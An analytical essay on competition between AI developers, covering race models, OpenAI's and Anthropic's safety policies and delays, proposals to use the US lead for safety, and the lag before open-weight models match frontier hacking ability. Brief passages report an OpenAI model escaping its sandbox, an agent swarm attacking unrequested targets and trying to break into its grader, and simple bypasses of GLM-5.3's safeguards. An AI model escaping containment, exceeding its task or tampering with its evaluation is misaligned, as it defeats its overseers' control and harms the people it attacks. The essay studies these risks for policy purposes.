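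The finding matters most for partial safety improvements that lead a cautious developer to release a system it would otherwise have kept back. Where rivals already deploy their most dangerous systems, each safety improvement reduces the danger directly, so the finding is not an argument against safety research in general.

### What the models leave out

In all three models, a disaster hurts careful and careless developers alike. The basic versions of Armstrong's and Emery-Xu's models leave out accidents that mainly hurt the company responsible. An AI company whose model deletes a customer's files may lose the customer, face a lawsuit and damage its reputation while its rivals gain. This risk gives companies a reason to be careful even if they care only about winning. The reason is weaker for rare catastrophes, because a company can sell a popular product for years before anyone discovers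 that it is dangerous.

In these models, the race also ends when somebody wins, whereas real companies release a new AI system every few months. Repeated competition makes restraint easier. Suppose a company gains G by skipping precautions once, but its rivals respond by skipping theirs in each of the next N rounds, and it loses C each time. The company is better off showing restraint if N × C is greater than G, so with many rounds to come, even a small loss per round can be enough to deter it. But a company that expects its next system to start an intelligence explosion may think there will be no later rounds, in which case the threat of retaliation won't deter it.

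Regulators are missing too. A government can require every company in its territory to take the same precautions, so that no company gains by skipping them. But the race also puts pressure on regulators. Abiri records that in a March 2025 submission on AI policy, OpenAI warned the American government of "a Chinese Communist Party determined to overtake us by 2030". Rendall and colleagues therefore worry about a race to the bottom in regulation as well as in companies' practices.

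Lastly, real developers learn from near misses, and a frightening accident can make several of them more careful at once. Armstrong's and Emery-Xu's models leave this out because teams choose their precautions only once. In the model by Stafford and colleagues, countries learn as time passes, but the first disaster ends the game, so nobody can learn from it.

### A promise that depends on rivals

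The clearest sign that companies expect competitive pressure on safety is in one of their own policies. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets out which abilities it considers dangerous and what safeguards a model with them needs. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) says that if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements". OpenAI attached four conditions to this. It would first

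- confirm rigorously that the risks had really changed;
- acknowledge publicly that it was making an adjustment;
- assess that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm;
- keep its own safeguards "at a level more protective", presumably than the rival's.

Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew immediate criticism. It resembles the runner-up's reasoning in the models, in which one team takes less care because another already has. The last condition slows this process but doesn't stop it. Even if each company stays a little more careful than the most careless one, standards can still fall whenever that company lowers its own.

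The clause makes more sense for some dangers than for others. Someone who wants help with a cyberattack will use whichever capable model has the weakest safeguards, so if a rival has already released one, strict rules at OpenAI prevent few attacks. But a model that escapes its developer's control is dangerous however many other dangerous models exist, so a rival's carelessness is a poor reason to relax precautions against escape.

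The clause covers any frontier developer, so a Chinese release could trigger it as easily as an American one. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 looks like the kind of system OpenAI had in mind. Anyone can download it, and it reportedly rivalled Anthropic's Mythos at hacking.

The law may limit how far such a clause can go. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to comply with Californian and European rules, commits the company not to deploy a model whose remaining risk is unacceptable unless it adds measures to reduce that risk. OpenAI itself judges whether the risk is acceptable, with advice from outside experts when it considers this appropriate. The company also said it would keep using the Preparedness Framework alongside the legal document. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company was rewriting the Preparedness Framework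 in August 2026 after a security breach involving the AI platform Hugging Face, so the clause may change.

### Have companies cut their testing?

Evidence that competition has led companies to test less is limited. When OpenAI updated its framework in April 2025, The Decoder noted recent reports that the company had greatly shortened its safety reviews since releasing GPT-4 in 2023. Competition grew much fiercer over those two years, so the timing is consistent with the theoretical models.

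A shorter review is not necessarily worse, though. OpenAI said in the same update that it could now improve models more often, sometimes without a major new training run, and that it was building automated tests to keep up. It still planned expert-led "deep dives." Automated tests can do in hours what took people weeks, but they find only the problems somebody thought to test for. To tell whether OpenAI became less careful, one would need to know how many serious problems its reviews missed before and after the change.

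In the summer of 2026, OpenAI paused its frontier training and moved resources into safety after an unreleased model escaped from its sandbox, a closed test environment (Heath 2026, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*). The simplest model of competition would not predict this response. By Constantin's account, OpenAI's new monitoring added about 20% to its use of compute.

That is a real cost but a modest one. Suppose the extra 20% applied to everything OpenAI does, and that its compute was still growing fourfold a year. The monitoring would then set it back by

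12 × ln 1.2 / ln 4 ≈ 1.6 months

of growth in compute. A shortage worth about 20 months of growth has left Chinese models only about four months behind. At the same rate, the monitoring would cost OpenAI about ten days of progress. The cost in customers could be greater. That September OpenAI stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan because it was short of compute, as reported by Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*.

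By then the company had also launched GPT-6 Astra, its most dangerous model yet by its own standards. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* says Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" threshold for hacking. With the right tools, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. OpenAI's rules required stronger safeguards for such a model, and the company added them.

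One can read this as proof that the rules worked under heavy competition, or as an example of the pattern that Stafford and colleagues described, since better safeguards allowed OpenAI to release a model that its rules would otherwise have blocked. Whether the total danger rose or fell depends on how well the safeguards work, which we can't determine from the release itself.

Mills reported in November that Anthropic and OpenAI were keeping back stronger models that they could not yet make safe enough. But a company can still use a model for its own research while withholding it from customers, and competition could make it less careful there without anyone outside noticing.

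The record of these companies shows that they feel competitive pressure and that at least one of their policies takes it into account. But they can still slow down after a serious enough safety scare, and their record overall does not show a steady fall in standards.

### Is the pressure from China or from the company next door?

American companies usually bring up China when they talk to governments about competition. In the race models, however, the nearest serious rival limits how careful the leader can be, and that rival is often another American company. In October 2026, OpenAI's and Google's best models were only five points behind Anthropic's on the Artificial Analysis index. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro briefly came between them but soon fell well behind the leaders.

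An index of public models can't show which developer is second, because the American companies keep their strongest models private. But the gap between those companies seems small, and staff who change jobs carry ideas between them more easily than to companies in China.

How careful developers are depends on both how close the race is and how much they mind losing, which may vary between rivals. Emery-Xu and colleagues point out that the United States would presumably have taken fewer risks over the atomic bomb if its competitor had been Britain instead of Nazi Germany. Armstrong and colleagues gave every team the same enmity, but their reasoning extends to teams with different levels of it. A rival that is Δ behind and has enmity e will accept defeat only if the leader's safety is no higher than Δ/e. For every rival to accept defeat, the leader's safety can be no higher than the smallest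 of these values.

Suppose again that complete precautions take 12 months. An American rival is one month behind, a Chinese rival is four months behind, and the Chinese rival's enmity is 1.

| American rival's enmity | Limit set by the American rival | Limit set by the Chinese rival | Leader's safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8% | 33% | 8% |
| 0.5 | 17% | 33% | 17% |
| 0.25 | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| 0.1 | 83% | 33% | 33% |

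The American rival constrains a developer more than the Chinese rival does, unless the American rival cares less than a quarter as much about losing. That is possible, because a company that comes second can still make a great deal of money, while a government may fear for its country's independence. But AI executives have staked fortunes and reputations on being first, and several distrust one another's judgement about safety.

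OpenAI has described competition between companies as an obstacle to dealing with AI's risks. In September 2026 its chief executive, Sam Altman, told Oreskovic (2026, *OpenAI's Sam Altman hints at pact with other AI companies*) that the industry needed to put egos and competition aside to deal with the risks. At a staff meeting, Altman had also discussed a voluntary pause with other labs, although agreement looked difficult. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) reports that in late November the company argued that a lab which holds back alone can lose ground to competitors, and said its own pause had put it at a competitive disadvantage. These statements also serve OpenAI's interests, because it would lose less by slowing down if its rivals did too. The November proposal, published as OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, also discusses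 competition between countries, so the company doesn't regard its American rivals as the only source of pressure.

The distinction matters for policy because the US government can regulate American companies without China's consent. A rule requiring every American developer to take the same precautions would keep any of them from losing its place to another by being careful. In the top row of the table, the rule would let the leader raise its safety from 8% to 33% before the Chinese rival had any reason to overtake. Where enmity between American companies is already low, as in the bottom row, the rule would achieve nothing, and only a longer lead, less burdensome precautions or less enmity between the two countries would help.

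## Can the leading country use its lead to slow down for safety?

If every American developer took the same precautions, the United States could use its lead over China to make AI safer. For example, if American companies could reach some dangerous level of ability four months before Chinese ones, they could spend up to four extra months on testing and safety research and still get there first. Some people in AI safety call this "burning the lead".

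The total is the same whether the companies stop or merely slow down. At half speed, a four-month lead lasts eight months instead of four, but they make only four months of progress in that time, so they still arrive four months late. A delay on the Chinese side would change the total. If American companies arrive T months late and something holds Chinese companies back by R months over the same period, a lead of L months keeps the Americans in front as long as

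T < L + R

R can be negative. If China steals a model or gets many more chips in the meantime, the lead runs out early. T also has to be long enough for the safety work, and the companies have to do that work instead of waiting.

### How much time is enough?

Most of the extra time would go to security and to alignment research, which tries to make AI systems behave as their developers intend. *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, a 2025 essay by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, describes four possible plans. Plan A needs a strong international agreement and allows about ten years. In Plan B, without such an agreement, the US government helps its companies lengthen their lead, and they spend one to three years on safety. In Plan C, a leading company spends much of its own two-to-nine-month lead on safety. In Plan D, the company won't give up much of its lead, and a small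 group of worried employees do what they can.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's Dario Amodei gives a figure close to Plan B's. He writes that "even an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the risk, if companies used the time for alignment. The table compares these periods with China's lag of about four months in public models.

| Plan | Extra time | Delay China would also need |
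|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt's Plan C | 2 to 9 months | None to 5 months |
| Amodei's extra year or two | 12 to 24 months | 8 to 20 months |
| Greenblatt's Plan B | 1 to 3 years | 8 to 32 months |
| Greenblatt's Plan A | About 10 years | Nearly 10 years |

If unreleased models double the American lead, each figure in the last column falls by about four months. Even then, the lead alone is long enough for only the shorter versions of Plan C.

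Others think that a year or two would not be enough. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports the AI Futures Project's view that making the risk very small will take many years, even with AI helping in the research. Since the American lead is "nowhere near that long", Lifland concludes that the United States probably needs an agreement with China. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, which Greenblatt and Lifland co-wrote with others, describes a scenario in which humanity delays superintelligence until 2040. In that scenario, all AI research becomes public and dozens of companies catch up with the frontier, so the United States gives up its lead and relies on the agreement for protection.

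Nobody has a good way to determine how long alignment will take. But a four-month lead can still be useful if researchers find the worst problems in the first months of work.

### When to spend the lead

*Against SURA* (Alexander, 2026) recommends using the lead as late as possible if there is no global pause. The companies that take alignment seriously would stop together for as long as their joint lead over the nearest other company lasts. They would stop just before superintelligence, so that they could study and get help from the most advanced AI they could still hope to control. Alexander calls the plan dangerous but finds it hard to think of a better one for a world that can't stop racing.

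Amodei gave a similar reason for seeing little sense in a pause in 2023. The models of the time had little ability to deceive people or act on their own, so studying their alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks today's models are capable enough to learn from.

A company that waits until the last moment to slow down has to recognise that moment when it comes. If progress is speeding up, a company that misjudges the date by a few weeks may already have built the system it meant to study first. Its lead may also have shrunk by then, or its managers may find a reason not to slow down.

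Lifland would pause research on more capable AI as soon as possible, partly to show Beijing that the United States is serious about a deal. If talks failed and China seemed determined to race, American companies would resume, but as slowly as they could without losing. However, if the United States uses months of its lead to send a signal in 2027, it may not have them later, when safety research could achieve more. Alexander objects to giving up the late pause for a tiny improvement in the odds of a global one. Whether an early pause is worth the risk depends mostly on how China would respond.

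### The call of September 2026

In his essay of 12 September 2026, Amodei asked AI companies to slow the rate at which their models gain new abilities, which he called "pacing the frontier". Companies would keep training models but take enough time to make them safe and let outsiders confirm that they are safe.

Amodei gave two reasons. AI had been improving much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. He was also alarmed that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. The agents hacked targets nobody had asked them to attack and tried to break into the program that was grading them. He feared that within six to 12 months, a more capable swarm could take over computers across the internet.

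His plan had three steps. First, companies would give independent evaluators the same kind of access as employees, which Anthropic immediately committed to doing. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones.

Amodei's rivals quickly agreed with him. Elon Musk replied "Dario is right" within hours, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would take similar steps, according to Global Times' *How US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown* (2026). Google's AI leadership agreed within a day, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*.

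People who agree that AI should slow down can still disagree about what to limit. On 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed "evolving limits" on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people. Reece (2026), in *Today's AI safety posts*, compared this with Amodei's proposals and concluded that Amodei worries more about how fast AI improves, while OpenAI's leaders worry more about how far it gets ahead of people.

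A speed limit uses up a country's lead gradually, and the government can relax it if a rival gets too close. A ceiling on ability uses up the whole lead unless the rival accepts it too, because the leader stops at the ceiling and the rival reaches it a few months later. OpenAI's version of the ceiling could rise as safety methods improve, which would reduce this problem but not remove it.

### What Anthropic has delayed

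On the same day, Anthropic announced that it had put off pre-training its next generation of models from November until at least January 2027. Pre-training is the first and usually the largest stage of training, in which a model learns from large amounts of text and other data. The company wants to use the time to protect the new model's weights from theft and improve the model's alignment. *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the delay will last at least six weeks and that Anthropic will extend it if it is not satisfied with its progress.

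Amodei said Anthropic delayed training its latest AI model because it wanted "to hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety" (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). No accident or security breach caused the delay, whereas OpenAI's delay that September had followed a model's escape onto the internet (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*).

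Anthropic also adopted a waiting period. For 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research on making future models more capable. This gives people some time to study the model before it starts work on its successor. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) asks Congress to require a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days as part of a law on frontier AI.

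A six-week delay is about a third of a four-month lead, but Anthropic loses much less than six weeks of progress because its researchers can keep improving their methods while the training run waits. Lifland estimates that the delay pushes back dangerous abilities by only two or three days, though he thinks his model slightly underestimates this. The 14-day wait is shorter but could slow the company more if it stays in force, because each new model would be available later to help build the next one.

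| Measure | Lifland's median estimate of the delay | Share of a four-month lead |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay to pre-training | 2 to 3 days | About 2% |
| 14-day wait after each model | 2 weeks to AI that fully automates AI research | About 12% |
| | 4 weeks to AI that does nearly all white-collar work | About 23% |
| 60- to 90-day wait after each model | 2 months to AI that fully automates AI research | About 50% |
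| | 3.5 to 5 months to AI that does nearly all white-collar work | About 90% to 125% |

The estimates are very uncertain. Lifland assumes that the longer wait begins in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model, which a real law might not do. The shares also depend on the assumption that Chinese companies lose no time.

A delay that barely shortens the lead can still be worthwhile. Anthropic gets six more weeks to secure its systems before the new model exists, while the lead shrinks by a few days. In recent months it has moved dozens of technical staff from developing new abilities to safety and security, and it is now moving over 100 more. It has also found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its own systems. These changes may matter more than the date of the training run, because they determine how much safety and security work the company does in the time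 it has.

### Amodei's condition for a pause

On 6 December, Amodei wrote on X that neither Anthropic nor the American industry should pause unilaterally, but that he would support "a truly global, verifiable pause that included China" (International Business Times' *Top AI Companies Keep Urging Caution With Its Development* (2026)). He thought the chances of this were "very low", especially for a pause that lasted long, but said that "we should try". According to The Express Tribune's *Anthropic CEO says US should only pause AI development if China does* (2026), he believed a global pause could give researchers at least one or two more years for safety work.

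Six days earlier, Amodei had called stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable". "Infeasible" is consistent with a pause being unlikely, but "undesirable" is harder to reconcile with his later support for a global pause. One of his reasons was that authoritarian states must not build AI first, and a pause that actually bound China would remove that worry. In the same essay, he wrote that Anthropic would also stop if it ever came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

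Amodei expects a looser slowdown instead. Democracies would regulate their own companies, while chip controls, action against distillation and better security would hold China back enough to make this feasible. He also thinks the Chinese Communist Party may see AI as a political threat and restrain it, as it once did with China's technology companies. In his view, the US and Chinese governments could also agree on a few limits.

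Amodei's argument depends on R in the inequality. To gain an extra year with a four-month lead, the United States would need to delay China by at least eight months, or China would have to slow itself down. If the real lead is eight months, a four-month delay would be enough. Nobody has shown that the measures he lists would produce either delay. American chip controls have been in force for more than three years, so only tighter controls would add to the delay, and researchers who have studied distillation closely doubt that Chinese labs would slow down much without it. Better security might help most by preventing a theft that would make R negative.

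### Would China gain ground?

Days after the September essay, Leavy (2026) criticized the proposal in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*. The objection is weak when applied to what Anthropic has done so far. By Lifland's estimates, China gains two or three days from the training delay and would gain less than a month even from the 14-day wait. The American lead would shrink by less than that because Anthropic has American rivals.

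The argument is much stronger against the law Amodei wants. If a 60- to 90-day wait applied only to American companies, China could close half of a four-month gap by the time AI fully automated AI research, and roughly all of it by the time AI could do most office work. A government that adopted the rule would need a way to slow China, or to suspend the rule if the gap became too small.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, accepts Amodei's reply that the United States has other ways to restrain China and a large enough advantage to take reasonable precautions. Those ways include three bills on chips and chipmaking that Amodei supports. A slowdown would also leave America's advantage in computing power largely intact. If American companies kept installing chips while they held back training, they might later regain some of the lead they had given up.

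A short lead would probably not be decisive, so losing a few months of it would be a smaller loss than Leavy's title suggests. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues. But he asks how a marginal advantage in models would turn into military domination, and why anyone should assume that the United States would still control an AI powerful enough to outweigh every other source of strength. People who expect an intelligence explosion have the most reason both to fear losing the lead and to want the safety work.

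### Would other American companies gain instead?

A single company can slow down for far less time than the whole country can before losing its lead. Amodei wrote that six weeks was "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. CA23 (2026), in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, expects Anthropic to have less than a month of lead it can use up when it matters. A company that paused for longer than that would fall behind, and its rivals would decide how carefully to build the most dangerous systems.

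The day before Anthropic announced its delay, Google DeepMind credited AI that improves itself for a large advance in its Gemini models. Connor Martin of the Council on Foreign Relations says OpenAI and Anthropic are in a kind of prisoner's dilemma, in which neither wants to slow down without some assurance that the other won't take advantage. Investors add to the pressure. AI stocks fell in the week after Amodei's essay, while OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to sell shares to the public.

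Amodei usually answers that a careful company can start a "race to the top". When recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he tells them to let the companies they turned down know, and he says those companies then nearly always take more interest in the practice. This may work for evaluations or security, which a company can adopt without losing much of its position, but it is less likely to persuade a rival to give up a lead.

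Amodei admits that a leader has more influence over others' standards but also "accelerates the field" by being ahead. Mowshowitz thinks this is a bad trade because Anthropic draws its rivals into a faster race to superintelligence in exchange for standards he considers far too low.

A joint slowdown, the second step of Amodei's plan, avoids this problem because the companies could use their shared lead over China instead of their small leads over each other. He notes that some useful forms of coordination face legal difficulties and would need government support, so the country can use its lead for safety only if Washington helps the companies coordinate.

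### Does a slowdown protect the leaders?

Global Times described the call as an attempt to preserve American dominance. Zhang Xiaorong, who runs a technology research institute in Beijing, told the newspaper that the front-runners wanted to turn a short-term lead into lasting barriers for others. Liu Dian of Fudan University argued that established companies can absorb the costs of tests and audits, while smaller ones would struggle. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, also criticized the proposal, calling it "a regulatory capture", meaning that the industry was trying to shape the rules for its own benefit.

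The newspaper pointed out that Amodei's essay appeared the day after reports of Anthropic's plans to go public, and that the company had committed to buying huge amounts of computing power, including more than $100 billion worth from Amazon over ten years. OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra only days before it endorsed a slowdown. In September it was fair to say that the companies had done less to slow down than their statements called for.

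Anthropic's later delay is some evidence that it wanted to do more than burden its competitors, since it held back its own next model and moved its senior researchers to safety work. But it announced the delay 11 days after its shares began trading, when it had already raised $81 billion, and Lifland estimates that the delay sacrifices little progress. The evidence is consistent with both sincerity and self-interest, and Anthropic probably has both motives.

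Liu's point about smaller companies is more about the design of the rules than the motive for them. A law that covered only the most capable models would exempt most start-ups. It would still burden a new company that was about to reach the frontier, but a powerful model is just as dangerous when its developer is new.

Liu's objection and Leavy's are also in some tension, because if a slowdown held back competitors more than the leaders, China would not gain ground from it. Both could be right only about different parts of the plan. American safety rules on their own would help China catch up, while the chip controls and the action against distillation would hold it back. Chinese analysts have good reason to object to these restrictions, which ask China to accept a slower pace while the United States tries to stay ahead.

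### Can anyone enforce the promises?

Anthropic made its commitments voluntarily and can change them. It calls the 14-day wait an experiment and says it may lengthen it, but it could also drop the wait if a rival pulls ahead. Outsiders would find this hard to notice, because they can see when a company releases a model but not when it finishes training one or what its researchers use the model for right afterward.

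Embedded evaluators are meant to fill this gap. Amodei compares them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. Anthropic has begun working with them, and the White House Accord on Super Intelligence recommended similar steps for the whole industry. An evaluator with an employee's access could check whether a new model was running research during its waiting period. Evaluators can report a company that breaks its promise, but they have no power to punish it. Their checks would give other companies some of the assurance that Martin says they want, but only if those companies let evaluators in too.

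Amodei therefore wants a federal law that requires evaluators at every frontier company and lets the government block the training or release of models whose safeguards are inadequate for their abilities. Lifland supports giving the government this power but expects arguments over almost every decision, because the science of assessing AI risk is still poor. He would prefer limits on the computing power that companies spend on AI research. A regulator could in principle count chips without deciding whether a model is safe.

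An American law would not bind Chinese companies, which is why Amodei insists that a full pause be verifiable.

### Would the followers slow down too?

So far the sums have assumed that Chinese companies keep up their pace whatever American ones do. But they learn from American models, so a slower leader may mean slower followers. Suppose that for every month of progress the leader gives up, the follower loses k months. The lead then shrinks by only 1 − k months, and the leader can arrive late by

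L/(1 − k)

months before the follower catches up.

| k | Four-month lead | Eight-month lead |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 months | 8 months |
| 0.25 | 5.3 months | 10.7 months |
| 0.5 | 8 months | 16 months |
| 0.75 | 16 months | 32 months |

If Chinese labs could only copy, k would be close to 1, and the lead would never run out. If the three American agencies that called distillation the core of Chinese labs' strategy were right, k might be large enough to give the United States most of the extra year that Amodei wants. But Chinese labs would continue their own research during an American slowdown, and it is doubtful how much distillation still helps them, so k is probably well below a half, though nobody has measured it.

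The effect also depends on what American companies slow down. A delay to training would affect followers only months later, when the next model would have come out, because until then they can still learn from existing models. Withholding a finished model deprives them of its outputs immediately. Anthropic has done this too, by pausing the general release of new frontier models until it has better filters against misuse. Withholding a model protects the lead, but it slows dangerous research only if the company also restricts what the model does internally.

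One company acting alone would have little effect on k, because Chinese labs can turn to another American company's models, as Z.ai did when Anthropic's safeguards hindered it. Chinese labs also depend less on American models as the gap closes, since a lab that has nearly caught up has less left to copy. A joint American slowdown might therefore last somewhat longer than the measured lead, but the extra time would be least certain at the end, when the Chinese labs were closest.

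## How soon do dangerous capabilities become freely available?

An AI that can break into computer systems is dangerous whichever country built it. While only a few companies have such a model, they can refuse requests, watch for misuse and close accounts. Those controls stop mattering once somebody publishes the weights of an equally capable model. The lag between the best closed models and the best open ones is the time defenders have to prepare, so it matters even to people who don't care who wins the race.

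For a dangerous ability c, the window is

W(c) = t_open(c) − t_first(c)

where t_first is the date of the first model with that ability and t_open is the date of the first such model that anyone can download. The best closed models are American and the best open ones Chinese. The window therefore depends on how far China is behind at that particular ability, and on how long Chinese developers wait before publishing their weights.

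### The lag at hacking

Hacking is the best-measured dangerous capability. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts two leading open models released in April and June 2026 four to seven months behind the frontier. Open models released between January and September 2025 were six to ten months behind.

The four-month figure comes from short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 matched the best models released four months before it on these tasks, and CAISI got the same result with its own tests. The seven-month figure comes from a simulated attack on a company's network that would take an expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far as a closed model nearly seven months older.

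Epoch AI put the average lag across all abilities at four months for 2026. That average can be misleading for dangerous capabilities, because a model can be close to the frontier at most tasks and far behind at hacking.

### Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3

Moonshot's Kimi K3 was such a model. In July 2026, UK AISI and CAISI asked it to turn 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser into working attacks. It never gained full control of the target, while the best American models did so in 20 cases on average. In the simulated network attack, it reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of these tasks.

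Kimi K3 completed the whole attack on a simulated network in one of ten attempts. The testers concluded that it could attack small, weakly defended systems by itself once somebody had given it a way in. Real networks may be harder to attack, since the simulated one had no defenders. Moonshot later published the weights, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure*.

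The Decoder suggests a possible reason Kimi K3 was weaker at hacking than at other work. If Moonshot trained it largely on Claude's answers, its training data would have included few advanced attacks, because Anthropic's filters block requests for them. If so, the filters gave defenders extra time.

On 14 August, Z.ai said its new model, GLM-5.3, was so good at exploiting security flaws that it would delay releasing the weights for two weeks while it strengthened its controls (Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026)). The weights became public around the end of August, about five weeks after the British and American testers had reported that neither Kimi K3 nor GLM-5.2 could complete a single exploit.

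Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview on 7 April. If GLM-5.3 was as good at hacking as Mythos Preview, the window for that level of ability lasted less than five months. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Anthropic researchers Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) think the two are comparable, because both can build complete attacks without human help.

Other results are less alarming. The security firm Irregular found that GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, the best result the firm has seen from an open model but still behind the leaders (AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026)). Epoch AI's Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, matched GLM-5.3 to the closed models of six or seven months earlier. Counted back from August, that is January or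 February, before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Anthropic sells closed models and benefits if open ones look dangerous, but CAISI also called GLM-5.3 the most capable open model at hacking. GLM-5.3 can probably do some of what made Mythos alarming, though less reliably.

Z.ai added safeguards, including training the model to refuse malicious requests and using systems that screen requests. Fasano and colleagues got round these safeguards in 64% to 100% of attempts with simple techniques that failed against Claude. People who run the model on their own machines can also switch off the screening or retrain the model not to refuse.

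### What Moonshot removed from Kimi K3.1 Pro

In October Moonshot tried keeping the knowledge out of the model from the start, which is harder to undo. The company had noticed that Kimi K3.1 Pro became steadily better at exploiting flaws as training continued. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that Moonshot traced the skill to security material in the general training data and to security exercises in reinforcement learning. The company removed both and kept the ordinary programming tasks.

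Moonshot then compared the filtered model with a version trained on all the data. Each model had up to three attempts to write a working attack on recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. The table gives the scores reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026).

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, filtered and released | 81.0% |
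| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, unfiltered | 90.5% |

Filtering doubled the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%, but the released model was still far better at hacking than Kimi K3. Without the filter, the score would have risen 57 points in just over three months. The filter reduced that gain by 9.5 points, about a sixth, or roughly two weeks of Moonshot's progress.

Hacking may be unusually hard to filter out, because much of it is the ordinary skill of understanding how a program works and where it goes wrong. Filtering might work better against dangers that depend on specialised knowledge, such as help with biological weapons.

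By Moonshot's own count, DeepSeek's open model was already better at hacking than the filtered Kimi, so attackers lost nothing.

*Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (Baptista, 2026) reports that Moonshot aims not to publish weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". Moonshot also said that Kimi K3.1 Pro was behind closed models that had been public for at least three months, though outsiders can't check this comparison, which used a private test. Other developers could adopt the same principle. If every open developer waited three months, defenders would always have that much notice, but the hacking ability available to everyone would still rise as fast as the closed frontier.

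### Can defenders fix enough in time?

In April 2026 the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, warned that AI that could cripple governments and businesses was close. "The timeline is not years, it is months," the alliance said, according to Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next*.

Defenders have to find each flaw, write a fix and get people to install it before attackers exploit the flaw. AI has made finding flaws much faster. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave selected defenders early access to Mythos Preview, and they found more than 10,000 flaws in critical software. Z.ai reported that GLM-5.3 had found 2,436 flaws in 269 software projects, some of them about 40 years old (SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026)).

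Repairs have been much slower. The security firm VulnCheck examined Anthropic's public ledger of flaws found by AI, and counted 217 marked as fixed and another 4,866 that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (November 2026). By that count, maintainers had fixed about 4% of them, seven months after Glasswing began and more than two months after Z.ai published GLM-5.3. VulnCheck's review was critical of the project, and the ledger may miss some repairs. But even if maintainers had fixed five times as many, nearly four in five would still be open.

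Maintainers fixed 217 flaws in seven months, an average of 31 a month. At that rate, they would fix 155 in a five-month window, and three more months would add fewer than 100. Fixing all 5,083 in five months would take about 1,000 repairs a month.

A company that can pay for it can fix flaws much faster. Microsoft fixed more than 1,400 in October alone, more than in any earlier full year, according to Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* (October 2026). But volunteers maintain much of the world's open-source software, and they can't hire hundreds of engineers. AI could write many of their fixes, though somebody would still have to check that each one works and breaks nothing else.

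Attackers exploit only about 1.4% of known flaws, a share that has changed little, according to VulnCheck figures reported in Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (November 2026). Defenders who can tell which flaws are most dangerous therefore don't need to fix everything at once. But the number of recorded flaws more than doubled, to over 100,000 by mid-November, so a steady share means attackers exploited about twice as many.

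A fix also protects only the people who install it. Chmura (2026), in *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk*, expected more attacks on known flaws in widely used software that users had not yet updated. Publishing a fix can help attackers by showing them where the flaw was, and AI shortens the time they need to exploit it. A window of four to seven months may be long enough for a large software company, but it is too short for many volunteer projects and for hospitals or power companies that rarely update their systems.

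### Early access for defenders, or limits on release

These figures support two policies. The first is to give defenders the most capable models before anyone else, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. Z.ai did the same on a smaller scale by letting selected security partners test GLM-5.3 in the two weeks before it published the weights. At the repair rate in Anthropic's ledger, two weeks is enough to fix about 14 flaws.

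Early access also requires deciding who counts as a defender. Z.ai argued that small security teams and open-source developers should have advanced tools, not only a limited number of closed-model customers (Baptista and Chen). Its criticism has some force, because open-source developers have some of the longest queues of flaws waiting to be repaired. But better tools for finding flaws will lengthen those queues unless the developers also get help with repairs.

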